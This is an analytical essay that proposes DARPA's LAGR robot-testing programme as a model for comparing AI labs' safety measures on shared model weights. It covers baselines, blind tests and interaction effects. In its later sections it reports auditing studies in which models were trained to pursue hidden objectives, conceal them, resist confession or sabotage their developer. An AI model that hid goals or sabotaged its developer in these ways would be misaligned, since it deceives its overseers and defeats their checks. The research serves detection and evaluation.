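# Comparing AI safety measures across competing labs: what DARPA's LAGR robot tests offer as a template

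## What LAGR was, and why AI safety measures are hard to compare

Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for long-range research. It ran from 2004 to 2008 and aimed to develop software that could steer a small wheeled robot across fields and woodland without human help. Teams from universities, companies and government laboratories wrote competing navigation programs for identical robots. About once a month, a government team ran each program over a course its writers had never seen and compared its speed with that of a reference program that stayed the same throughout.

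Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a measurement problem much like DARPA's. Competing companies publish figures on how well their safeguards work, but each company tests its own model, using tests and conditions it chose itself. Outsiders therefore cannot use those figures to determine whose safeguards are better. Part of LAGR's design would carry over to AI fairly directly. Other parts are harder to apply because the leading companies do not share their models with one another, and because a safeguard is often built into the model it is meant to make safe.

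### Off-road robotics before LAGR

Off-road robots of the 1990s typically built a three-dimensional map of their surroundings with laser range finders or stereo cameras, used hand-written rules to decide which ground they could cross, and planned a path over it. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) describes these robots as brittle and prone to repeating the same errors. It also cites a National Academies report for the claim that off-road speed in difficult terrain had only doubled in a decade. Larry Jackel created LAGR and managed it until 2007.

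That report is the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), and its appendix on autonomous mobility gives reason to doubt any such figure. The committee found no standard measures or procedures for assessing off-road performance. It warned that speed, the obvious measure, could mislead anyone who didn't also know the terrain, the weather and how much the operators had learned about the route beforehand.

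The speeds in the appendix illustrate this. One American group reported up to 35 km/h in a Humvee on rolling meadow, with only large trees and shrubs as obstacles. A German project reported 10 to 25 km/h in open country with a small tracked vehicle, for which obstacles were less of a hazard than for a wheeled vehicle of the same size. In 1999 trials at Aberdeen, Maryland, the US Army's Demo III vehicles missed a goal of 10 miles an hour (16 km/h) and steered around clumps of tall grass as if they were solid. These speeds aren't enough to conclude that the first group had the best software, because the vehicles and terrain differed.

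The committee could not even tell from published reports whether the Army's Demo III programme, which began in 1998, had outperformed its predecessor, Demo II, which ended in 1996. It thought this was reasonable to assume, but there were "too many uncontrolled variables" to confirm it. The old algorithms, run on faster computers, might have matched many of the newer vehicles' feats. The programmes had focused on successful demonstrations and had run few controlled tests.

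The committee suggested that robot developers compare software the way yacht racing crews test changes to their boats. Conditions at sea vary so much that a crew can seldom tell whether a change made its boat faster. Crews with enough money therefore sail two identical boats, alter one, and adopt the changes that make it faster than the other. LAGR came close to this method, whether or not its organisers got the idea from the committee.

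By then DARPA had begun to fix the testing. The Perception for Off-Road Robotics programme (PerceptOR), LAGR's direct predecessor, set out to establish the state of the art in autonomous navigation, according to Jackel's talk from the time, *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments run by a group independent of the developers. The group allowed no rehearsal and kept the courses hidden from the system operators until testing was over. The vehicles made 296 runs and covered 130 km in 110 hours. Emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22 over the programme. By its end, the most reliable system typically crossed desert at 66 cm a second, about half walking pace, and drove 90% of the distance by itself. The testers also scored measures such as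 waypoints reached, failure rate and use of communications bandwidth, according to the Carnegie Mellon team's *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments*.

The National Research Council's committee had looked for numbers like these without finding any. But the PerceptOR teams equipped their vehicles with different mixtures of cameras, lasers and radar, so a better score could come from a better sensor. LAGR kept the blind, independent tests and removed the differences between vehicles.

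### The programme and its test cycle

In most earlier DARPA robotics programmes, a team built or adapted a robot, then wrote the software that ran its motors and sensors, and only then began the research it had promised. Jackel and colleagues recall that this was expensive and made results extremely hard to compare, because every vehicle was unique. Software was also hard to compare in DARPA's better-known Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the desert. The machine-learning blog post *DARPA project* gives the example of a team with a motorcycle competing against a team with a Hummer.

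For LAGR, Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center built a fleet of identical robots, each about the size of a supermarket trolley. It designed and built twelve of them in seven months, in time for the opening meeting. The teams had four hours of training at that meeting and got their robots to avoid simple obstacles the same day.

LAGR began with eight teams, each of which received two robots. They included Stanford University, Georgia Tech, the University of Pennsylvania, the research institute SRI International, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Net-Scale Technologies, a small company that worked with Yann LeCun's group at New York University. Scientific American's *No Directions Required* puts DARPA's payments at $2 million to $3 million a team, or $16 million to $24 million for all eight. This funding let DARPA require the teams to hand over working code on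 a schedule, and that power matters for any imitation of LAGR. The programme had two 18-month phases, and teams had to beat the reference program by a modest margin to reach the second.

After three months of getting used to the robots, the teams began a regular cycle of tests. Each team wrote its code, tried it on its own two robots, and sent it to the government, so neither the team nor its robots had to travel. DARPA's testers loaded the code onto an identical robot at the test site, gave it the satellite coordinates of a goal, usually 100 to 200 metres away, and started the run. Each program had three runs at the course and could use what it had learned on earlier runs in later ones, as NYU's project page explains. The team watched from home over live video and data feeds. Afterwards DARPA gave all the teams the complete logs of the runs, and the next test used a different course. About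 70% of the tests covered in the organisers' 2007 account took place at various spots on Fort Belvoir, an Army base in Virginia, and the rest in New Hampshire and Texas.

NIST, the US standards institute, took part in the project, and its account, *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)*, reports 27 tests, 13 of them in the first phase. That works out at one every five or six weeks, slightly less often than the monthly tests the organisers describe, but far more often than in earlier robotics programmes, which ended with a single large demonstration. Much of the difference was due to cost, because earlier programmes had paid to bring whole teams and their vehicles to one place.

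In the last test, in San Antonio, the testers placed the goal directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers four feet (1.2 metres) high. A robot that could detect obstacles only a few metres ahead would drive straight towards the goal, enter the dead end and search along the wall for a way out, while one with a longer range would turn aside early. According to Scientific American, many teams' robots lacked the longer range, but after two runs they had usually mapped the whole wall and went around it.

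### How much the robots improved

All eight teams passed the first phase. In its final tests, their programs drove at 1.2 to 2.2 times the speed of the baseline, a reference program, and DARPA set a goal of three times the baseline speed for the second phase. While that phase was still in progress, Jackel and colleagues concluded that LAGR had cut the time needed to double performance from ten years to less than 36 months. This is their weakest claim, because the ten-year figure spans different vehicles on different ground, the sort of comparison the National Research Council's committee distrusted, while the LAGR figure comes from one type of robot and a common baseline. The claim also fits only the faster teams, since a program that ran at 1.2 times the baseline speed had not doubled performance.

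Accounts of the final result disagree. LeCun told Scientific American after the San Antonio test that the best systems ran 2.5 times faster than the baseline, which falls short of DARPA's goal. Some later summaries of the programme report a threefold gain in average speed, which would meet it. Accounts of the first phase also conflict. NYU's page lists the group's first system at 2.5 times the baseline and describes it as the fastest of all the contestants as of March 2006, but the organisers report a maximum of 2.2 for the end of the phase.

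Probably nobody is wrong here, because the ratio depends a great deal on the course. In *A Multi-Range Architecture for Collision-Free Off-Road Robot Navigation* (2009), Sermanet, Hadsell and colleagues from the same group reported small trials of their later system against the baseline at two places in New Jersey. At Sandy Hook, among trees and bushes, their system took an average of 114 seconds to reach the goal and the baseline took 365, a ratio of 3.2. At a park in Holmdel, where a wide stand of tall grass lay between start and goal, the times were 254 and 504 seconds, a ratio of about two. On both courses the baseline got stuck in vegetation until a person stepped in, so adding or removing a single thicket could have changed the score considerably.

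There were also very few runs, two of each at Sandy Hook and one of each at Holmdel. Sermanet and colleagues say that statistically significant field tests were hard to arrange because batteries took hours to recharge, computers failed to start and the schedule was tight. The best teams therefore seem to have finished somewhere between two and three times the baseline, and more precise figures don't deserve much weight.

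One test does not settle the order of the teams either. Sermanet and colleagues had the top-rated system in the government's tests at the end of the first phase, but SRI's system won at the end of the second. *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal* (Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues, 2009) reports that SRI's system outperformed all nine other teams in the final blind tests. That makes ten teams, whereas Scientific American counted eight. The membership changed between the phases: Stanford left to concentrate on the Grand Challenge, a University of Colorado team replaced it, and NIST switched from writing its own code to combining the best of the other teams' code.

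LeCun found it hard to tell whether people would see LAGR as a success. That may be true of LAGR as robotics, but it clearly made progress as a way of comparing software. In 2002, a national committee had been unable to say whether one programme's vehicles were better than another's. By 2008, the argument was over whether the best programs were 2.5 or 3 times as fast as a common reference.

### The same difficulty with AI safety measures

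An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. There is no separate list of rules for a programmer to read or exchange. The developer sets the weights by training the model, broadly in two stages. Pre-training adjusts the weights using an enormous quantity of text until the model is good at predicting text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that human or automatic graders prefer, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Some developers release the finished weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Others keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet.

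Here, a safety measure is anything a developer adds to make an AI system behave more safely. Some post-training methods are safety measures that change the model's weights. Other measures, such as system prompts, filters and monitors, leave the weights unchanged. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A filter blocks dangerous requests or answers. A monitor, often a second model, checks what the first model is doing and can raise an alarm or stop it. One product may well use all of these at once.

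Suppose developer A reports a failure rate of 2%, meaning its system did the unsafe thing in 2% of test cases, and developer B reports 6%. A's safety measure may be better, but A may also have started with a model that was less likely to give dangerous answers. A's test may consist of crude requests that almost any system would refuse, while B hired skilled people to disguise its requests. Or A may have tested a plain chat window, where the worst outcome is a bad answer, while B tested an agent that can run code and send email, and so has many more ways to go wrong.

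It helps to write this out. Let F(m, s, t, d) be the failure rate of model m with safety measure s, on test t, in setting d. The two developers have published F(m_A, s_A, t_A, d_A) and F(m_B, s_B, t_B, d_B). All four terms change between the two figures, and nothing in the figures reveals how much of the gap belongs to s. To compare the safety measures alone one would need

F(m, s_A, t, d) − F(m, s_B, t, d),

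with the model, the test and the setting the same on both sides. Even this difference might hold only for the particular m. A filter that rescues a badly behaved model may add next to nothing to one that already refuses nearly every dangerous request.

It would help if each developer also published its model's failure rate without the safety measure, since that shows where each model started, but this is not enough to compare the measures. If A's measure lowers the rate from 10% to 2% on crude requests, and B's lowers it from 8% to 6% against skilled attackers, A has the larger reduction but B may still have the stronger safeguard. The Army committee had a similar problem comparing its two generations of vehicles, because better algorithms and faster computers had arrived together. A new AI model usually comes with both new weights and new safety measures, so a lower failure rate does not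 show which of them caused the improvement.

Test conditions can affect a score as much as the model does. The AI developer Anthropic tested its models on Embody, a suite of robot-control tasks, with several robot bodies and several ways of controlling them. Averaged over nearly the whole suite, the scores ranged from 0.115 for the older Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, but a model's score depended as much on the body and the control interface as on the model itself. The same model could look weak when it set motor torques directly and strong when it supervised a ready-made controller, or the other way round. These scores measure ability rather than safety, so they can't be used to infer failure rates. But tools and interfaces determine what a model can do in a test, including harmful acts, so they probably affect safety scores too.

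Nobody appears to have proposed LAGR before as a pattern for testing AI safety measures, so this adaptation is original analysis and untested. Competition on shared safety tasks has a precedent, however. Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* presents a competitive benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and reward. The concern behind it is that an agent may cause harm while pursuing its goal, such as a household robot that steps on the cat while hurrying to fetch coffee.

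Five parts of LAGR's design are relevant to comparing AI safety measures, but some transfer better than others. The first is the platform that every team works on and is tested on, which was the robot in LAGR and would be a model with fixed weights in the AI case. The second is the baseline, an unchanged reference system that runs on every test so that testers can score the others against it. The third is the use of unannounced tests. No LAGR team saw a course before its program drove it, and the AI equivalent is a set of test cases that no developer has seen or trained on. The fourth is the deployment setting, or how closely the test conditions match those in which people will use the system. LAGR's testers drove a real robot over real ground, whereas an AI developer may test a bare model and then sell it with tools, memory and filters added. The fifth is repetition. DARPA could run 27 rounds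 because it paid for the robots, the testers and the teams, whereas competing AI companies have no common funder.

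## Identical robots and identical model weights

Every LAGR team worked with the same mechanically simple robot. Sermanet and colleagues report that it weighed 109 kg, was 1.2 metres long and had a top speed of 1.3 metres a second, a fast walk. Two electric front wheels drove and steered it, with two casters at the rear. Two pairs of stereo cameras covered a combined 120 degrees ahead. The robot also carried a GPS receiver, a motion sensor, encoders that counted wheel turns, and a bumper that registered collisions. Three computers ran the team's vision and planning software, and a fourth handled low-level control.

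### One machine with replaceable software

Jackel and colleagues describe the robots as identical "within manufacturing tolerances", but the software mattered as much as the hardware. Each robot came with a working navigation program, the baseline, split into modules for measuring distance from stereo images, detecting obstacles and planning a path. *Learning Robots*, a page by the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), describes a documented interface that allowed a "partial or total swap" of these modules. A team with a new idea for telling bushes from rocks could replace only the obstacle detector and run both versions over the same ground. If the robot arrived sooner with the new detector, the team could attribute the improvement to that detector, or at least to its combination with the old planner.

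NIST took this further by combining the other teams' code through a "plug-and-play" controller and entering the combinations in eight of the last nine tests.

Sermanet and colleagues tested how processing delay affected their robot, which had begun to hit obstacles as their vision software grew slower. They set up a course in a New Jersey picnic area with eight large trees, two barrels and two picnic tables. They kept the course and the obstacle detector the same throughout and changed only the delay between taking a picture and sending a command to the wheels, so they could attribute differences in performance to the delay. At 360 milliseconds the robot did much better than at any other setting, particularly at avoiding a barrel three metres from the start. At 510 and 660 milliseconds it usually hit that barrel but often got round the other obstacles, and at 960 it crashed repeatedly.

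### What DARPA left out

Jackel and colleagues list three problems in crossing rough country: telling solid objects from ones a robot can push through, seeing far enough ahead to avoid dead ends, and walking over extremely rough ground. LAGR addressed only the first two, both problems of perception. DARPA left walking to a companion programme, Learning Locomotion, in which a small four-legged robot crossed boards of artificial terrain. The LAGR robot was meant only for ground where solid obstacles were no more than about 5 cm high.

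DARPA also left out laser range finders and radar, which Scientific American says were allowed in the agency's driverless races. The organisers do list infrared sensors on the LAGR robot, but these worked only at short range. Sermanet and colleagues say DARPA omitted the laser range finders and radar deliberately, to advance robot vision and machine learning. The omission made the task harder, because the robot's stereo cameras could measure distance only to 15 or 20 metres at best, and often gave no distance or a wrong one where the picture was too uniform, too repetitive (as with tall grass) or washed out by the sun.

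Using identical robots made the results less general. A vehicle with a good laser would have avoided some of these difficulties, so how the LAGR programs ranked is weak evidence of how they would rank on such a vehicle. Some of the software also depended on this particular robot. Sermanet and colleagues planned short movements from a large table of manoeuvres recorded while people drove the robot, and they would have had to record the table again for a different vehicle.

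An AI platform would share this weakness, but it has the advantage that copies of a weights file can be identical, unlike any two robots. Testers would still have to fix the model's settings, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but this only requires agreeing on a few numbers.

A bigger difference is that a LAGR team's code ran on the robot without altering it, while a safety measure that works by training changes the model's weights, which are the platform. Such measures can share only their starting weights. Safety training may also damage unrelated abilities, so a tester has to measure those as well.

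### Separating the method from the model

The case for a common platform is partly statistical. Suppose every developer uses the same test in the same setting, so that only the safety measure and the model vary. The failure rate of model j with safety measure i is then

F_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij + ε_ij.

Here μ is the average failure rate over all the measures and models. The method effect α_i is how far measure i's failure rate, averaged over all the models, is above or below μ. The model effect β_j is the same difference for model j, averaged over all the measures. The interaction γ_ij is the effect specific to pairing measure i with model j, such as when a measure happens to suit one model. The error ε_ij is chance variation.

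If one company tests its measure P only on its own model 1, and another tests its measure Q only on its own model 2, the gap between their published figures is, apart from chance,

F_P1 − F_Q2 = (α_P − α_Q) + (β_1 − β_2) + (γ_P1 − γ_Q2).

There is one number on the left and three unknown differences on the right. Running more test cases reduces the chance error but does nothing to separate the three. If both companies use model 1, the gap becomes

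F_P1 − F_Q1 = (α_P − α_Q) + (γ_P1 − γ_Q1).

Testing every lab's safety measures on identical model weights removes the effect of differences between models, just as LAGR's common robot removed the effect of differences between robots. How well a measure works can still depend on the model it is applied to, and removing that interaction from the comparison requires at least two shared models.

The table shows how much this can matter, using invented failure rates for two models without a safety measure and with each of two measures.

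| | No measure | Measure P | Measure Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 18% | 10% |

P is better than Q by six percentage points on model 1, and Q is better than P by eight on model 2, but the companies' published results don't show this. The first company publishes a final failure rate of 12% for P on model 1, and the second publishes 10% for Q on model 2, so Q looks slightly better. If they also publish their starting failure rates, P looks better, because it removed 18 percentage points and Q removed only 10. If each company had owned the other's model, both would have published 18% and the measures would have looked equal.

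The four rates with a measure in place average 14.5%. P averages 15% over the two models and Q averages 14%, so each method's effect is only half a point. The formula gives an interaction of 3.5 points in every cell, seven times as large. Q is better on average, but that fact is almost useless to someone who has to protect model 1.

Changing the scale, for instance by comparing proportional reductions instead of percentage points, can remove some interactions but not this one. The order of the two measures reverses between models, and any sensible change of scale keeps their order on each model.

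Safety research has found real interactions of this kind, although the evidence is uneven. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) divides the variation in about 60,000 safety results among the model, the test and the harness (the prompts, tools and control code through which a model acts). The harness alone accounted for only 0.5% of the variation, but it moved one model's safety score on one test by as much as 47.5 percentage points, so the small overall share was a poor guide to particular cases. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) fits almost the same formula as the one above to 34 models in six deployment conditions, with the model's family in place of the individual model. It uses the formula to describe the variation, not to test its significance.

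*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) comes closer to comparing methods. It retrains models from four families using several methods that save computing power, and measures how safety changes. Gemma models became less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while Llama models held up best, and the paper reports "clear method-by-model heterogeneity". But only one of the pairwise differences was statistically significant, and none of the methods was a safety measure. The results are a reason to check whether a safety measure's effect depends on the model, but they don't show that such interactions are usually large.

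### Which safety measures can move to a shared model

System prompts are the easiest safety measures to move between models because they are only text, and a tester could paste one company's prompt into any open-weight model. It is less clear that the result would be fair. A prompt works only as far as the model's training has taught it to follow such instructions, and a company words its prompt for its own model. A prompt's effect would therefore probably depend heavily on the model it is used with.

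Filters probably transfer best, because they are separate programs that can sit in front of any model. Suppose a filter blocks half of all harmful requests, whether or not the model behind it would have refused them. It would cut a failure rate of 30% to 15% and one of 20% to 10%, so the proportional reduction measured on the shared model would carry over to another one. The assumption fails if the filter mostly catches requests that the model would have refused anyway. The company would also have to give the testers the filter or run it for them on its own computers.

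A monitor that reads only what a model writes or does can move to the shared model as easily as a filter can, if that model provides the same kind of record, such as its reasoning or its commands. Other monitors read the model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it works. Those numbers mean different things in different models, so the developer would have to retrain the monitor on the shared model. The testers would then be comparing methods for building monitors rather than the monitors the companies use.

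A company can't transfer its safety training directly from its own model's weights to another model's. It has to repeat the procedure on the shared model with the same data, training code and graders, some of which it may not want to reveal. Some methods start from a model that has only been pre-trained, and others from one that already refuses most dangerous requests, so a shared platform needs both versions. The available computing power also limits which methods can be entered. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) limited each method to one graphics processor and about 30 minutes, so few of the proposed methods used reinforcement learning.

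Some measures are applied during pre-training, for example by adding material about safety to the training data, so they cannot be applied to a finished model. The closest substitute is to train the finished model further on the same material, but this may lead labs to underestimate how well the original method works.

### Comparisons on one fixed model

Researchers already run small versions of the LAGR comparison on open-weight models. They usually give a model's size in billions of weights, so a "4B" model has four billion.

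*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) applies six defences, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to the same three models, which have 1B to 8B parameters. It compares each defended model with its undefended original, using the same prompts and settings over five matched runs. In four cases where a defence had worsened another risk, the study also retrains the original model on ordinary school mathematics problems. LAGR did not need this control, which helps to separate the effect of the defence from any change in behaviour that retraining itself might cause.

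*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller example, with models that take both pictures and text. Its safety measure combines a monitor with extra training. Before each new token (a word or part of a word), a small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates whether the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate passes 0.8, an adapter (a small set of additional weights) switches on for the next eight tokens and steers the answer towards a refusal or a safe alternative. Each new warning restarts the count. When the adapter is off, the original model runs unchanged.

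On four models, they compared this with leaving the same adapter on all the time and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The comparison with the always-on adapter isolates the value of the switch, much as a LAGR team could isolate one module. The scores below are averages over five safety tests, and higher is safer.

| Model | No measure | SafeRI | Adapter always on | DPO |
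|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 86.54 | 87.70 | 84.68 | 83.18 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.57 | 88.28 | 87.83 | 84.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.56 | 88.88 | 89.41 | 88.85 |
| Llama3.2-Vision-11B | 83.49 | 84.27 | 85.64 | 86.74 |

SafeRI ranks first on Qwen3.5-4B, followed by the permanent adapter and then DPO, but the order is reversed on the Llama model. These real results show the same pattern as the invented example, with smaller numbers. A company that tested only on Llama would choose DPO, which gave Qwen3.5-4B a lower score than using no safety measure.

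A large part of the interaction may come from differences in the models' scores before treatment. On a set of plainly harmful instructions, the untreated Llama model gave a safe response 90.5% of the time, and DPO raised this to 98.2%. The untreated Qwen3.5-4B scored 99.6%, which left almost no room for improvement, and DPO lowered its score to 91.0%. Another test includes harmless questions that look dangerous, and models lose points for refusing them. DPO lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on that test by 13 points and Llama's by fewer than five. If starting scores do explain much of the interaction, testers could anticipate some reversals by looking at the untreated models first.

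On Qwen3.5-9B, SafeRI, the permanent adapter and DPO scored within about half a point of one another on safety, but they differed in how much general ability they preserved. Across three tests of general ability, the untreated model averaged 67.85, SafeRI 67.64, the permanent adapter 60.44 and DPO 44.95.

Ma and colleagues also give results for SafeWork-R1, a 72B model whose developers trained it for safety by their own methods. Its safety average of 90.11 is the highest in the study, but the researchers don't conclude that its training method is better, because its "different backbone and non-public training data preclude a controlled comparison" (the backbone is the underlying model). Comparisons between competing companies nearly always have both problems. The researchers had SafeWork-R1's finished weights and could run any test they liked on it, but they still couldn't isolate the effect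 of its training method.

For a controlled comparison, Ma and colleagues rebuilt two other published defences, SafeProbing and DTR, and adapted a third, IMMUNE, all on Qwen3.5-9B. SafeProbing scored 88.07, DTR 86.14 and IMMUNE 82.32, which puts two of the three below the untreated model. The comparison is weaker than LAGR's because it holds the model fixed but not the effort spent on each method. Each DARPA team had every reason to make its own code work, whereas Ma and colleagues implemented their rivals' methods themselves. They also chose SafeRI's threshold and eight-token window after trying several values on Qwen3.5-9B, using largely the same tests that appear in the results.

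### Several teams, one model with a secret

In 2025 Anthropic held the model fixed for a different purpose, to compare ways of investigating it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the experiment, drawing on interviews with two of the researchers. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude to pursue a hidden objective. The researchers taught it 52 invented quirks of reward models, the automatic graders used in post-training. One quirk was that the graders like recipes to include chocolate. The researchers trained Claude to please the graders instead of the user, and then to conceal this when asked.

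Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and it failed.

Access to the weights and data probably made the difference. But only one team had restricted access, so we can't separate the effect of access from the effect of the team, just as we can't separate the method from the model in the formula above. The fourth team might have struggled even with the weights. The teams couldn't swap access and repeat the test, because by then they knew the answer.

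AI investigators avoid this problem because a tester can start any number of them from the same state. In Anthropic's July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the same game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers acknowledge that they developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the rates may be lower on a new case.

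One model with one secret is also a narrow test platform. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 56 models, all copies of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they used two ways of implanting it (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) and two ways of training the model not to confess. A single AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Changing the tools while keeping the same investigator comes close to LAGR's replaceable modules.

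The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text. The usefulness of a tool depended heavily on the target. Tools that read the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The same tools lowered it by three to four points on targets with the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only on the easiest group, they would have recommended tools that lower the success rate on targets with stronger training.

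Their best tools did not need the weights, but this may not conflict with the result of the 2025 game. Some of these tools make the model write the user's next message or continue raw text, which many commercial chat services don't allow. The investigators and the hidden behaviours also differed between the two studies.

AuditBench gives less information about false alarms because all 14 behaviours were present in the models tested. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also included harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This was an easier task than AuditBench's because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

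### Why companies keep their best weights to themselves

The cleanest comparison would be to test every company's safety measures on every company's best model. The companies would have to share their weights with each other, and they have strong reasons not to.

Labs have a commercial reason not to share their weights, because the weights are their product. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model without paying for it, study how it works, or use its answers to train a competitor. DARPA didn't have this problem, because no team's business depended on keeping the robot's design secret. No neutral body has built a leading AI model for competing companies to share.

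The other reason is security, which matters more as models become more capable. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its service, but it can't recall weights that someone has copied. Each additional lab that holds the weights gives thieves another place to steal them. Safety training offers limited protection after a theft, because further training can wear it away even when nobody intends to. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that had received safety material before their final round of training. One 4B model gave in to 7.7% of attacks when half of the examples in that final round concerned safety, and to 17.3% when none did. The examples in the second case were ordinary instruction data, not chosen to make the model dangerous.

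Outsiders with ordinary customer access can measure a model's failure rates, but they can't apply a rival's training method to it or attach a monitor that reads its activations. The fourth team also had this kind of access when it failed to find Claude's hidden objective.

### From small models to large ones

That leaves open-weight models as the shared platform, and many of the controlled comparisons use small ones because they take less compute to train. The evidence so far is mixed on whether the results hold for larger models.

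Zhao and colleagues tested rival training methods on three sizes of the same model, Qwen3. Their own method adds a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the model learns from its own written reasoning about both safety problems and ordinary tasks. They compared it with two earlier approaches, Safety Pretraining and Alignment Pretraining, and with a model that had no such stage. They measured the share of attacks that succeeded after a final round of training with no safety examples.

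| Model | No added stage | Safety Pretraining | Alignment Pretraining | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 37.1% | 28.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 17.3% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.6% | 15.9% | 18.0% | 5.1% |

The method from Zhao and colleagues is best at every model size, by a wide margin. A trial on the smallest model would have picked the right winner but not the right runner-up at 8B, where Safety Pretraining beats Alignment Pretraining after losing to it at 1.7B and 4B. The table uses adapted versions of these two methods, trained on different amounts of data, so it is better evidence about whether a ranking holds across model sizes than about the merits of the original methods.

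SafeRI's results are less encouraging for small-scale trials. Leaving the adapter on all the time lowered Qwen3.5-2B's safety score by nearly two points compared with no measure, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's by nearly three. Someone who had screened methods on the 2B model would have discarded the measure that scored best for safety on the 9B model, although it also reduced general ability, which might have been reason enough to reject it anyway.

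Large differences between methods therefore seem more likely than small ones to hold when model size changes. This is roughly what one would expect, but two studies are very little evidence, and neither compares its methods on a model larger than 11B. The main AuditBench results come from a 70B model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their tools may work differently on others. These findings don't settle what would happen on a leading commercial model, which may behave differently for reasons other than size, including its existing safety training. A comparison on shared weights should at least use models from two families and in two sizes, and publish the result for each model separately, because an average would hide any reversal.

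## The fixed baseline and how scores are computed

Because the robots were identical, DARPA could compare programs on the same course, but it changed the course every month so that no team could memorise it. A program that averaged 0.8 metres a second in one test and 0.5 in the next might have got worse or might have run on harder ground. The testers ran the same unchanging baseline program on every course to tell which.

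The baseline came from PerceptOR, and Jackel and colleagues rate it as the state of the art in 2004. According to Sermanet and colleagues, it planned routes over a grid map that scored how easily the robot could cross each square. It gave every team a working system to improve on, and the testers also used it to measure how hard each course was. If the baseline took twice as long on a new course as on last month's, they could treat the new course as about twice as hard.

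### The baseline ratio

DARPA divided a team's average speed on a course by the baseline's average speed on the same course. If speed means the length of the course divided by the time taken to cross it, the baseline ratio is

R = v_team / v_baseline = t_baseline / t_team.

The times below, for two 100-metre courses, are invented. Those for the first course are realistic, since *Learning in a Hierarchical Control System*, by Albus, Bostelman and colleagues, describes courses about 100 metres on a side and runs that typically lasted less than four minutes.

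| | Baseline | Team | Baseline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First course | 200 s (0.5 m/s) | 125 s (0.8 m/s) | 1.6 |
| Second, harder course | 400 s (0.25 m/s) | 200 s (0.5 m/s) | 2.0 |

The team drove more slowly on the second course, but its ratio rose because the harder ground doubled the baseline's time and added only 60% to the team's. The team therefore appears to have improved.

That conclusion assumes that a harder course slows every program by the same factor. Written with logarithms, the time that program p takes on course c is

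log t_pc = μ + π_p + δ_c + γ_pc,

where μ is an overall average, π_p is how slow the program generally is, δ_c is the difficulty of the course, and γ_pc is the interaction between the two. Dividing one time by another on the same course cancels μ and δ_c but leaves the interaction, just as sharing a model did with failure rates.

The baseline's own weaknesses could produce such an interaction. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a grid map like the baseline's works badly unless the robot knows its position accurately, and that GPS fixes are often poor or missing in thick woods. Moving the test from a meadow to a forest could therefore raise the ratio of any team with a better way of tracking position, even if that team had changed nothing since the month before. A rising ratio is better evidence of progress if the rise holds across several kinds of terrain.

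The geometric mean suits these ratios better than the arithmetic mean, which can favor either the team or the baseline depending on whose speed is the denominator. Suppose a team is twice as fast as the baseline on one course and half as fast on another. The arithmetic mean of its ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which makes the team look faster. Dividing the baseline's speed by the team's also gives an average of 1.25, which makes the baseline look faster. The geometric mean, found here by multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root, is 1 in both cases.

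The robot's top speed of 1.3 metres a second also limited the ratio. On the first course, where the baseline drove at 0.5 metres a second, the ratio could not exceed 1.3 / 0.5 = 2.6. On the second, the limit was 5.2. At top speed, the robot took about 77 seconds to cross 100 metres, so DARPA's second-phase goal of three times the baseline speed was impossible on any 100-metre course that the baseline crossed in less than about 231 seconds. That is close to the four minutes Albus and colleagues give for a typical run. The best systems' final figure of 2.5, which LeCun gave Scientific American, may partly reflect the robot's top speed.

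### From speed to failure rates

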